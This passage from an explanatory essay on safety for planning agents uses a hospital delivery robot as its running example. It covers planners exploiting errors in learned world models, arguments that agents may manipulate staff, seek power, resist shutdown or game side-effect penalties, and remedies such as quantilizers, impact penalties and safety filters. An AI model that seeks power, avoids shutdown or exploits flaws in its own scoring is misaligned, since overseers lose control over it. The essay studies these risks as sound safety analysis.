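Nobody can write a formula for "the nurse has the medicine" in terms of camera pixels, so engineers would probably train a network to recognize it from labelled examples. Suppose this network misclassifies 1 predicted outcome in 1,000, which would give it 99.9% accuracy in an ordinary test. Among its errors, it classifies packages lying on the ward's front desk as delivered, because nurses often stood beside the desk in its training pictures.

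A planner tests the network much harder than this test does. If the planner scores 9,000 action sequences, as LeWorldModel's can for a single plan, it will encounter about nine errors, assuming they are spread evenly. Leaving the package on the desk takes 8 minutes and finding the nurse takes 9, so the planner chooses to leave it on the desk.

For any plan *a*, we can write the predicted cost as the true cost plus an error:

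*ĉ(a) = c(a) + e(a)*

The planner keeps the plan with the lowest *ĉ*. A plan can have a low *ĉ* because it is good, or because *e* is strongly negative. The winning plan is therefore more likely than an average plan to be one whose cost the model underestimates, and a longer search gives the planner more chances to find such a plan.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in planners that aim for a goal image. On a simulated task in which the agent has to go through a door into another room, they used the DINO-WM world model and carried out the best plan after each round of search. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. They also compared plans across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68%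 of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them. On the door task, the predicted cost was almost no better than chance at distinguishing failing plans from successful ones.

The error on the door task was in the world model's predictions of movement, which a later section covers. The agent recovered from many of these failures by replanning. It succeeded 88% of the time when it stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan from wherever it had ended up. Tian and colleagues expect the same exploitation wherever a planner optimises against a learned reward model, but replanning would help less there. A robot can detect a mispredicted movement because its camera shows that it is in the wrong place. If it puts the package on the desk, however, everything happens as predicted, and the network again counts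 the package as delivered when it is applied to the real desk.

### Byrnes's critique of LeCun's cost module

In LeCun's 2022 design, the fixed intrinsic cost measures how bad a state is, like discomfort in an animal. LeCun suggested it could include hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social terms such as finding human company rewarding. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that an agent built on these suggestions would probably try to escape human control.

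Byrnes starts with the drives that have nothing to do with people. A robot's equivalent of hunger is a low battery. If the world model predicts that staff might not recharge the robot, then plans that give the robot control of its own power supply will score better, including plans to manipulate the staff. Pain and curiosity lead to similar plans, because people could cause the robot pain or leave its curiosity unsatisfied. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the argument that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Engineers could remove these three drives, but Byrnes thinks an agent may need curiosity to work at all. He adds that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same reasons to seek power.

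Byrnes argues that people can have these drives and still make good colleagues because most also have innate drives towards kindness and following norms. He adds that nobody knows how to write such drives into a cost function. LeCun's paper mentions them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes fills in the details. In his version, people would score video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether someone is praising the agent, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of these scores, then freeze it and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

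Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and gives them a constant supply of heroin, so that they praise it in their delirium. This scene could receive top marks on every question. He claims only that the design provides no strong reason to think the agent wouldn't do this.

The last part of his argument is that the agent has to generalise in two ways to situations that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the data on which a model was trained. The frozen network has to score scenes that its labellers never saw, and the critic, which learns from past costs, has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. In both cases the agent's own search tends to find the inputs that these models misjudge. If the network gives good scores to films of happy people, the agent might edit the films until some strange visual texture gets an extremely good score. In planning,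 any unusual course of action whose cost the critic underestimates will look better to the agent than it is.

### Leventov's modified architecture

Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, replied with changes to LeCun's design, which Leventov calls H-JEPA. His main addition is an "Altruism Controller", which keeps statistics on how much the prosocial and self-interested terms contribute to each plan. For example, saving power might normally dominate a robot's plan for opening a cupboard, but people's happiness should dominate its plan for a whole day. If self-interested terms influence a plan unusually strongly for its context, the controller triggers more planning at a higher level or has the configurator reset the part that proposes actions.

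Leventov also proposes extra critic modules trained to judge whether a plan follows the standards of fields such as ethics, physics and psychology. He acknowledges that people disagree about these standards and that a trained network may be unable to learn them. The Altruism Controller could also fail. If the robot can tamper with its own components, nothing in the design is secure, including the fixed cost. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinion counted, he would have no idea what code to write for the extra critics.

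A more basic weakness is that the controller measures how much the prosocial terms contribute to a plan, but nobody knows how to write those terms. If the learned score is highest for the people in the heroin beds, the controller will rate the plan as exceptionally altruistic and will not flag it.

### Which objections apply to a delivery robot?

Byrnes directs his critique at agents that could do human-level scientific research. A hospital robot needs far less ability, and some of his objections matter less for it. Its objective doesn't need a term for human happiness, so it has no reason to drug people to make them happy. It can also do without curiosity, because it can learn its world model from recordings, as the systems in section 2 did. Engineers can write a rule that sends the robot back to its charger when the battery reaches 20%. The robot still needs power for its delivery, but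 securing next month's supply adds little to a plan with a ten-minute horizon.

The network that judges "delivered" still has to generalise, for example to night-time and to new nurses' uniforms. The whole delivery is too long to plan in detail, so the robot will probably also need either a critic or learned subgoals. Narrow tasks expose these networks to fewer unfamiliar situations, but the planner still searches for their errors. Moving through a door is a very narrow task, yet Tian and colleagues' planner ended up failing about half of the problems it had already solved.

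Byrnes considers adding a penalty for anything out of distribution. He sees some promise in this but worries that the obvious versions would stop an agent from learning or inventing anything new. That seems acceptable for a delivery robot, because the hospital doesn't want it to invent new ways of making deliveries. However, unfamiliar states are hard to detect. Tian and colleagues tried several novelty scores on predicted states, and none reliably separated failing plans from successful ones. The failing plans' predicted final states usually looked as ordinary as real ones, because the search had selected them for looking like the goal.

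Leventov's controller might be more useful here than in the agent he had in mind. After thousands of similar trips, a hospital would know what share of a plan's score normally comes from speed, battery use and distance from people. A plan with a very different mix would be worth stopping to check.

### What "delivered" means in a latent state

A cost function for the delivery has to refer to things such as patients, nurses and packages, but the numbers in a latent state aren't labeled as any of these. Finding the concepts that people care about inside a learned model is called ontology identification.

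The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained on labelled examples to read one feature from the latent state. Waldner and colleagues used probes with DINO-WM in their cube-pushing experiment, including one that read the cube's position. In the version of their agent that treated the rules as binding, the planner discarded any action that the probe predicted would put the cube in a forbidden place. The cube stayed entirely out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of 400 runs, 5.9 times the rate for an agent without rules. Allowing a safety margin for errors in perception raised the figure to 88.7%.

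The rule was ambiguous, which added to the difficulty of perception. A rule against entering a cell might apply to the cube's centre or to its whole base, and an engineer could check it at each time step or continuously along the path. Waldner and colleagues found that compliance rates differed greatly between these readings, although all of them were faithful to the rule. "Delivered" is at least as ambiguous. It might mean that the package is on the ward, that a nurse is holding it, or that she has signed for it. A probe that detected one of these perfectly would still be wrong if the hospital meant another.

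Even a probe that works well can stop working when engineers retrain the world model. For example, a latent state might hold just two numbers, first the distance between the package and the nurse, then the brightness of the room. The task cost is the first number. After retraining, the model stores the same information in the opposite order. Its predictions are just as good, but the old cost now measures brightness, so the robot looks for the darkest room instead of taking the medicine to the nurse.

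In general, we can multiply every latent state by an invertible matrix *R* and adjust the predictor to match:

*z′ = Rz* and *f′(z′, a) = R f(R⁻¹z′, a)*

The new model makes equivalent predictions, but a fixed cost *w·z* now computes *w·Rz*, which may measure something else. Training may do nothing to prevent this. For example, the Gaussian distribution that LeWorldModel's training favours is unchanged by any rotation.

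A goal picture is more robust to a change of encoder, because engineers can run it through the new one. If *R* is a rotation, all the distances stay the same. Otherwise, the ranking of near misses can change, so a package on the desk might now be rated closer to the goal than a package held by a different nurse.

Byrnes sees this as a problem for LeCun's combination of a fixed cost with a world model that keeps learning. In the discussion below Byrnes's essay, Leventov suggested that the higher levels of the world model should change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all within five years, so that people and the other modules can keep up. More simply, a hospital could keep a set of labelled scenes, retrain the probes after every update, and refuse to use the new model until the probes pass.

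This would catch swapped numbers but wouldn't settle cases where the new model makes finer distinctions. If the old model classified everyone in hospital clothing as a patient and the new one separates patients from visitors in borrowed gowns, someone has to decide which group the original rule was about.

### Readable world models

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* presents a more ambitious solution, claiming that if people could fully read and edit an AI's world model, they could align the AI without understanding its plans or values. The cost could then refer to the concept of a delivery itself, instead of something visible that usually accompanies one. Engineers could retrain the existing agent towards that target, or keep only the world model and either train a new policy on it or write a search algorithm for it by hand. LeCun's design is fairly close to this last option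 because it already has a separate planner.

The essay gives two main reasons to expect world models to be readable. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that useful concepts such as "tree" reflect the structure of the world, so different learners should arrive at roughly the same ones. The second is that the planner and the rest of the agent all have to use the world model, which should favour a consistent internal format. If researchers worked out this format, they might be able to interpret the whole model at once.

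The essay also describes evidence that existing systems lack a unified model. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked about the tower, the model answered accordingly, but when asked about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. The essay suggests that more capable systems may organise their knowledge better, which is possible but hard to test in advance.

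Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that a world model can describe the same situation in many ways, so depending on its training, it may contain several rough matches for one human concept and none for another. The search for good concepts would then have to influence how the model learns. Another reader was optimistic about objects such as chairs but very pessimistic about abstract ideas such as human values. Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, people can read a concept only if the AI has learned it faithfully and they can understand it.

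The distinction between concrete and abstract concepts is encouraging for the hospital, since packages and doors are concrete. "Patient" is less concrete because it depends on hospital records as well as appearance, so a robot should probably use a database or a wristband rather than its camera to determine who is a patient. But concrete features can be difficult too. For example, the orientation of the cubes in section 2 was recovered poorly.

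### Changing a world model with words

*Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a world model that people can change by writing to it. If someone tells a robot with such a model that the floor is slippery, that one correction can affect its plans for every task, whereas an agent without a world model would need separate training for each.

They tested the idea in Messenger, a simple game on a 10 × 10 grid. The player has to fetch a message and bring it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. A short manual describes how each character moves and which of the three roles it has (for example, the researcher stays still and is the goal). The model learned what the words meant from about 100,000 recorded games and their manuals. In the hardest test, it had to simulate games with new combinations of characters, each with at least one changed attribute. The model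 used an attention mechanism that matches each character to its description, because a standard Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, generalised less reliably.

The researchers also simulated an agent that shows its plan to a person before acting. The agent practised only inside its world model, with a near-perfect scripted expert correcting its moves. It then played the real game, where a successful delivery earns 1.5 points in total and hitting the enemy loses 1. On the hardest games, agents whose world model used the manual averaged 0.62 points, compared with −0.21 for those whose model did not. A version given a perfect interpretation of the manual averaged 0.91, so misreading the manual still lowered the agent's score considerably.

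The game resembles the hospital delivery, and the manual serves partly as a task specification because it states who should receive the message. If the model misreads it, the predicted plan shows the message going to the wrong character, and a reviewer can object before anything happens. But a program supplied all the feedback in this experiment, and the model received every character's identity and position directly instead of having to find them in an image. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their grid worlds "severely underrepresent the real world". Reviewers can also catch only mistakes that are visible in the prediction. A nurse could tell from a predicted video that the robot was heading for the wrong ward, but not that the box contained the wrong dose.

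## How can an agent be made to do enough and then stop?

A delivery has a clear end, but a planner can always put more effort into it. Suppose the hospital has found a faultless test for "delivered", and its robot scores each plan by the true probability that the nurse gets the right medicine by 10:20. Driving to the ward in the usual way scores 99%. Calling both lifts in advance and holding them raises the score to 99.5%. Also wedging the fire doors open and sending a second robot with a duplicate box raises it to 99.9%. A planner that maximises this probability picks the last plan, because the score ignores the people waiting for a lift.

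The problem continues after the handover. The robot may be 99.9% sure that the nurse has the box, so it could go back to check again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but a maximiser will pursue even a tiny gain if there is no penalty for doing so.

Engineers could penalize effort. If each minute of preparation carries a penalty of 0.1 percentage points, the robot will spend five minutes to gain 0.9 points, but it won't spend ten minutes for the same gain. But if the penalty covers the robot's time and not other people's, the robot might ask a porter to stand guard at the lift.

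### Why different goals lead to the same means

Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot needs computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals to get more of both. If it can copy itself, it also has a reason to spread the copies out, so that losing one matters less.

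The argument applies beyond chess, and section 3 called its general form instrumental convergence. Most goals concern the future, so an agent can usually do more for its goal if it is still running and still has that goal. Extra resources, knowledge and options can't make its best plan worse if acquiring them has no downside. An agent that always picks its best plan will therefore tend to protect itself and gather resources, whatever its goal is.

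Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, turned part of this argument into theorems. Let *L* be the set of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about from one position, and *L′* the set it can bring about from another. If *L′* contains everything in *L* and more, then for any goal *u*

*max u(l) over L′ ≥ max u(l) over L*

A robot with a master key card can do everything it could do without one, and it can also open locked doors. Tarsney supposes that the agent's goal is drawn at random, in a way that treats all outcomes alike and rules none out. Such an agent is more likely to choose the larger set of options, *L′*, than the smaller set, *L*. It is almost certain to do so if *L′* extends *L* in every direction, as an all-purpose resource like money might allow.

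The theorems assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that it gives nothing up by taking the larger set. Real choices rarely meet the second condition. If fetching the key card takes three minutes, the robot can no longer arrive three minutes earlier, so neither set contains the other.

Tarsney also proved that no ranking by power can settle all such cases. For example, an agent might have to choose between two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the rest prefers the first position, because its chance of being content is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of getting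 that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the goal. Tarsney expects the theorems to be more predictive for agents that could gain near-absolute power, and a delivery robot surrounded by staff and locked doors is not such an agent.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorem rests on counting the end states an agent can reach. Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good, or stay on and later settle in either of two rooms. If each of these three end states is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is the better choice two times in three. With more rooms, staying on is even more likely to be the better choice.

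Thorstad replies that engineers could replace the "off" state with a large closed network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep. If counting states predicted behavior, most agents would enter the network and never leave, which would easily fix the danger. If that seems absurd, because a sensible agent would value counting sheep no more than being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do. He adds that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on others it might have had.

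His other objection is that a thing can be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't rob banks, because he has other values. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes the same distinction and adds that pursuing a useful thing has drawbacks. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the milk. Gallow finds only a few biases in agents with random goals, towards keeping their present desires, having more choices later, and leaving less to chance. The last bias makes the hospital robot hold the lifts.

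*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow with an argument that doesn't need random goals. If a goal takes time, an agent that is shut down early achieves less of it. The paper concedes that this shows an incentive to avoid shutdown but not how strong it is, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do. Even a ten-minute delivery gives the robot this incentive, though only for ten minutes.

I find no reason in these objections for the hospital to relax completely.

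Thorstad accepts that goals could go badly wrong if people had to hard-code them as simple instructions, but he doubts that advanced systems would need goals in that form. When he gave GPT-4o, an older language model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up the research. A planning agent lacks the background understanding behind that refusal unless engineers put it into the costs. Its task cost is a hard-coded goal, so it is closer to the case that Thorstad accepts could go badly wrong than to GPT-4o.

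### Tasks with a limited scope

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has discussed building agents that only carry out limited orders. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, contrasts them with agents that pursue long-term goals on their own initiative. A task here is something the agent can finish with a bounded amount of effort, which requires that the agent not keep rating the result higher as it puts in more work. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* adds that the agent should be able to accomplish the task once and for all, within a limited space and time.

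Such an agent can ask its user questions before and during the job, and it needs only as much power as the job requires. People also have less to specify, since a safe way to cure cancer should be easier to describe than everything that matters morally. Arbital still rates the problem as extremely hard and warns that the people who give the orders face continuing temptation to misuse the agent. A critic commenting on the page objects that humans would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. That is a serious difficulty for an agent that runs a company, but less so for one that delivers medicines in a hospital, where a nurse already decides which medicines go where.

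Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that nearly all practical work already consists of bounded tasks. He imagines advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translating a book or designing a part, rather than a single agent with one overarching goal. A translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. Seeking resources for the long term would waste effort on such a task, so training for efficiency should discourage it. Drexler recognises that an economy full of these services would still accumulate resources and improve its technology, as today's economy does, without any one agent planning it.

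He also recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a narrow goal can justify an enormous subgoal. An agent that wants to play the best possible game of chess could turn all the matter it can reach into chess-playing machinery. Although the game is bounded, the goal of playing it as well as possible doesn't limit the resources the agent uses, and neither does the goal of "the highest possible chance of delivery".

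A narrow set of actions and the short planning horizon mentioned in section 3 both weaken the argument as it applies to a hospital robot. If the robot can only drive, stop and call lifts, it can't recruit a porter. But it can still hold a lift by parking in the doorway, and it can do a lot of damage in ten minutes. A learned critic could lengthen the horizon without anyone noticing. If engineers train the critic on whole days of deliveries, it may learn that waiting inside the lift helps with the next call.

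Suppose the hospital caps the score so that all plans with at least a 95% chance of success score the same. All three plans from the start of this section now tie. The planner no longer has a reason to prefer wedging the doors open over leaving them shut, so it picks whichever plan its search finds first. Arbital lists two other relevant problems, "mild optimization" (not trying too hard) and "low impact" (changing little besides what the task requires).

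### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a proposal for mild optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer would begin with a distribution of actions that people already trust, and then look for good ones.

For the hospital, the trusted distribution *γ* might come from records of porters' trips. The quantilizer ranks the trips by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to *γ*. The trips it keeps have a total probability of *q* under *γ*, so it has to divide their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. Its probability *p(a)* of choosing a plan *a* is therefore *γ(a)/q* if it keeps the plan and 0 if it doesn't. In either case,

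*p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q*

Let *h(a)* be the harm that the plan causes, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *h(a)* and adding up over all plans gives

*Σ p(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)h(a)*

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. With *q* = 0.01, a risk of 1 in 100,000 becomes at most 1 in 1,000. Nobody has to define *h*, so the bound also covers harms that the hospital never thought of. Because porters stop when the job is done, the robot will tend to stop then too.

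The quantilizer's risk can equal the bound. If both *γ* and the score favour speed, the fastest 1% of trips may be those in which a porter ran. If all the collisions happened on those trips, the quantilizer's risk will be 1 in 1,000.

A similar bound applies to a planner that draws *N* plans from *γ* and keeps the best. The probability that a particular plan turns up among *N* draws is at most *N·γ(a)*, so *N* takes the place of 1/*q*. With 9,000 draws, a risk of 1 in 100,000 could become 9%. The cross-entropy method from section 2 lacks even this protection, because it stops drawing from *γ* after the first round.

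The guarantee is useless when the trusted distribution is not safe enough. If 1 trip in 50 causes harm, then for *q* = 0.01 the upper bound on the probability of harm is 2, which rules nothing out. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the robot quantilizes each decision separately. With *q* = 0.01, each decision multiplies the bound by 100, so five in a row multiply it by 10 billion. The robot should therefore choose among whole trips. A quantilizer also can't find a plan that the trusted distribution doesn't contain. If no porter has ever delivered to a new wing of the hospital, a robot that chooses from the best 1% of porters' trips can't deliver there either.

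A less obvious problem with trust is that the same movements may cause more harm when a robot makes them than when a porter does. A porter who leaves a trolley in a corridor will probably hear about it and come back, but a robot that repeats the porter's movements may not. The bound applies to the harm that plans cause when the robot carries them out, and records of porters are only indirect evidence of that harm.

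### Aiming for an acceptable range

A quantilizer still favours high scores. An aspiration-based agent instead has a range of acceptable results and aims for an average result within it. Suppose a ward needs 10 to 12 bags of saline by the evening. An agent that earned a point per bag would keep bringing them until the store was empty, but one that aspires to 10 to 12 has no reason to exceed the range.

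An agent asked to deliver 10 to 12 bags on average has to adjust that range as its situation changes. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a method for doing this at each step. In the simplest case, with a single criterion, the agent first works out the lowest and highest average totals it could reach after each action. If it takes the service lift, it could deliver anything from 0 to 20 bags on average, so it keeps the range of 10 to 12. If it takes a small trolley, it could deliver at most 8, so it shifts the range down to 6 to 8. It would then fall short on average unless it had also given some chance to an action that delivers more. If an action allows only a narrow set of results, such as 10.5 to 11.5 bags, the agent narrows the range to fit.

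Suppose the agent heads for the lift, which is free half the time. If the lift is free, the agent could deliver 0 to 24 bags, and if it is busy, 0 to 16. The original target range of 10 to 12 bags ran from 50% to 60% of the way between 0 and 20. The agent keeps these percentages, so it now aims for 12 to 14.4 bags if the lift is free and 8 to 9.6 if it is busy, which still averages 10 to 12.

In general, let *Q_min* and *Q_max* be the lowest and highest averages possible after the action, and *V_min(s′)* and *V_max(s′)* those possible from the next state *s′*. An end *e* of the range becomes

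*e′ = V_min(s′) + r·(V_max(s′) − V_min(s′))*, where *r = (e − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min)*

The average of *e′* over the possible next states is *e*, because *Q_min* is the average of *V_min(s′)* and *Q_max* is the average of *V_max(s′)*. The paper relates this simple rule to quantilization and notes that it isn't feasible with more than one criterion, such as bags delivered and energy used. The main method handles several criteria, but its ranges can shrink over time.

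This approach removes the motive for endless checking. An agent that maximised the probability of delivering 10 to 12 bags would gain by counting them again and again, but a recount is of no benefit to an agent whose average is already acceptable.

But the robot could average 11 bags a day by delivering none on half the days and 22 on the others, and the ward would never get what it needs. The range also doesn't restrict the method, so the robot could deliver 11 bags through fire doors wedged open. And the agent still has to maximise to find *Q_max* and *V_max*, even though it doesn't carry out the resulting plans. If its search exploits an error in the world model, as Tian and colleagues' planner did, these limits will be too high, and the robot will aim for the wrong place in the true range.

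### Penalising side effects

Keeping an agent's impact low requires a different kind of remedy. A side-effect penalty depends on how much the outcome of the agent's action would differ from a baseline, such as the outcome if it did nothing. Researchers developed the best-known versions between 2018 and 2020 and tested them in small simulated worlds.

Attainable utility preservation, by Turner and colleagues, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Apart from scaling, the penalty for action *a* in state *s* is

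*penalty(s, a) = (1/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|*

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and *Qᵢ* is how well the agent could then do at the *i*-th of *n* auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent multiplies the penalty by a weight and subtracts the result from its task score. Suppose the robot's auxiliary goals are to reach the charger, the laundry and the roof. If it does nothing, its chances of reaching them are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. With a master key card they would be 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, so taking the card has a penalty of (0 + 0.15 + 0.3)/3 = 0.15. The formula penalises gains as well as losses, so it directly addresses instrumental convergence.

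Relative reachability, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. It would discourage the robot from smashing a vase, which no later action can restore, but not from taking the key card. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method rewards the agent for staying able to do other tasks later. That reward alone could lead a robot to stop people from eating the last sandwich, in case a later task requires it. The method therefore uses a baseline to leave out tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

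The early tests were simple grid puzzles. In one that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, the shortest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner, where it was stuck for good. A slightly longer route kept the box movable. Two standard reinforcement learning agents learned the short route, because the reward didn't depend on what happened to the box. SafeLife, from 2019, offered larger puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life. Patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules, and a careless move by the agent can destroy a whole pattern. In 2020, Turner and colleagues reported that a penalty with just one random auxiliary goal let agents complete SafeLife tasks while avoiding many side effects.

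The choice of baseline causes much of the trouble. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase then broke, as it would have in the baseline, so the agent avoided a penalty. A hospital robot with this baseline might deliver a painkiller and then take it away, because the patient would have stayed in pain if the robot had never acted.

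Using the starting state as the baseline creates the opposite problem, because it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that people make. A third option, which the formula above uses, compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. This removes the reason to undo the delivery. But if the robot has already sent a trolley rolling towards the stairs, the baseline includes the crash, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to stop the trolley. "Doing nothing" can also be dangerous, for example when the robot is moving fast towards a bed.

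The hospital also has to choose the penalty's weight. If a delivery is worth 1 point and the weight is 10, any plan with a penalty above 0.1 scores worse than staying in the pharmacy. If the weight is too low, the robot will hold the lifts. A planner can also exploit the penalty itself. A participant in the Arbital discussion warns that a powerful agent with a naive penalty might reorganise the whole universe to minimise its "impact".

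A planning agent can at least use its world model to predict both the action and the baseline, but the obstacle is the amount of computation. With 10 auxiliary goals and a search of 9,000 sequences for each, checking 9,000 candidate plans would take over 800 million predicted sequences. Engineers would probably train a network to estimate the *Qᵢ* instead, and the planner could exploit the network's errors, as it can with a learned task cost.

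## How can safety limits be enforced while the agent plans?

A penalty for collisions, like a penalty for side effects, works only if its weight is right. The alternative is a hard limit, which removes unsafe plans before the planner compares the rest.

### Penalties and hard limits

Route A takes 4 minutes with a 2% chance of a collision, and route B takes 9 minutes with a 0.1% chance. Suppose the planner minimises

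*minutes + λ × (chance of a collision)*

where λ is the number of minutes the hospital would give up to prevent one certain collision. Route A costs 4 + 0.02λ and route B costs 9 + 0.001λ. The two are equal when 0.019λ = 5, so the planner takes route A if λ is below about 263 and route B if it is above.

At λ = 1,000, route A totals 24 and route B totals 10, so the robot takes route B. Then ward staff complain about slow deliveries, and an engineer multiplies the weight on time by ten. Route A now totals 60 and route B totals 91, so the robot goes back to route A, through the main corridor. The engineer didn't change the safety term, but its weight relative to time is now a tenth of what it was. With a 0.5% limit on the chance of a collision, the robot would take route B in both cases.

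The diagrams in LeCun's slides show guardrail objectives as costs beside the task cost. As drawn, the guardrails are penalties rather than hard limits, because a planner that minimises a sum of costs can accept a higher guardrail cost to lower the task cost. LeCun also writes in the slides that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints", which sounds like a hard limit.

A penalty reliably enforces a safety limit only if it outweighs anything the agent could gain by breaking the limit. In section 2, the guardrail cost of 1,000 for breaking the collision limit worked because no delivery was worth more than that. Suppose the hospital sets the cost of a failed delivery at 5,000 because a drug is urgent, and the service lift is out of order. Staying in the pharmacy now has a cost of 5,000, while route A may have a cost as low as 1,004, so the robot takes route A and breaks the limit.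 To enforce the limit whatever the task is worth, the hospital's engineers have to make the planner discard any plan that breaks it.

They could also have an algorithm adjust λ, raising it whenever the chosen plan breaks the limit. The hospital would then need to set only the 0.5% limit. After the tenfold change in the value of time, the algorithm would raise λ past about 2,630, and the robot would keep using route B.

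### What the limit applies to

Researchers often state this kind of problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a cost for each step, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The constrained version adds a second cost that measures harm, and a budget *d* for it. The agent looks for a policy that will

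*minimise E[c(1) + … + c(H)] subject to E[k(1) + … + k(H)] ≤ d*

Here *c(t)* is the task cost at step *t*, *k(t)* is the harm cost, and *E* is the average over many runs.

A limit on average risk still allows the robot to take a riskier route on some trips. Let *k* be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and let *d* be 0.005. The robot can take route A on 21% of its trips and route B on the rest, which brings the average risk to almost exactly 0.5% and the average time down to just under 8 minutes. The people in the main corridor on the route A trips face a 2% risk. An average can also treat a rare, severe injury the same as frequent minor ones. If *k* measures injury on a scale from 0 to 100, one injury of 50 in a hundred trips counts the same as a bump of 0.5 on every trip.

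The hospital can instead limit the probability of harm for each delivery. This rules out the mixture, because route A exceeds the limit whenever the robot considers it. But the limit has to cover the whole delivery. If the robot plans again every second and allows each new plan a 0.5% chance of harm, the total risk can be much higher than 0.5%. The robot therefore has to count the risk it has already taken during the delivery.

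The strictest option is a limit that must hold on every run, such as "no delivery may ever involve a collision". Neither route meets this limit, and even a parked robot might not, since a visitor can walk into it. An absolute limit has to cover something the robot can control, such as never driving too fast to stop within the clear space ahead.

### When no plan meets the limits

A robot that finds no acceptable plan in the pharmacy can stay there and report this. Failing to find one is more dangerous when the robot is travelling down a corridor at 1.5 metres per second, because it keeps moving while it searches. A planner that uses penalties still returns the least bad plan it found, but one with hard limits returns nothing if no plan meets them, so it needs a fallback that engineers have prepared in advance.

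The fallback also has to work from wherever the robot is. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) defines a state as recoverable if a backup policy, such as braking, can start there, avoid all failures for a fixed number of steps, and end in a state where the robot can remain safe. To keep the robot in recoverable states, a safety filter checks each proposed action. If the action leads to another recoverable state, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter applies the backup policy.

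A robot that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, as long as the filter predicts the next state correctly. The filter accepts only actions that lead to a recoverable state, and after one step of a safe stop, the robot can still complete the rest of the stop safely.

Suppose the hospital robot has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.75 metres to stop from full speed. If the planner proposes another half-second at full speed, the robot will cover a further 0.75 metres before braking, so the filter should allow this only with at least 1.5 metres clear. The filter should require extra room where people might step out of a doorway. The hospital also has to decide where stopping is acceptable, because a robot that brakes in front of a resuscitation team could delay them and harm a patient.

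### Blocking an action before it is too late

A filter that reacts only when the robot touches someone can't prevent the collision. Shields, control barrier functions and reachability analysis identify earlier which actions to block.

A shield is built from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model with a finite number of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose a robot uses a passage of seven cells that is too narrow for it to pass a hospital bed. The robot enters at cell 1 and moves one cell per step. A bed may appear at cell 7 at any moment and move towards the robot at two cells per step. The rule is *G(¬collision)*, or "never collide".

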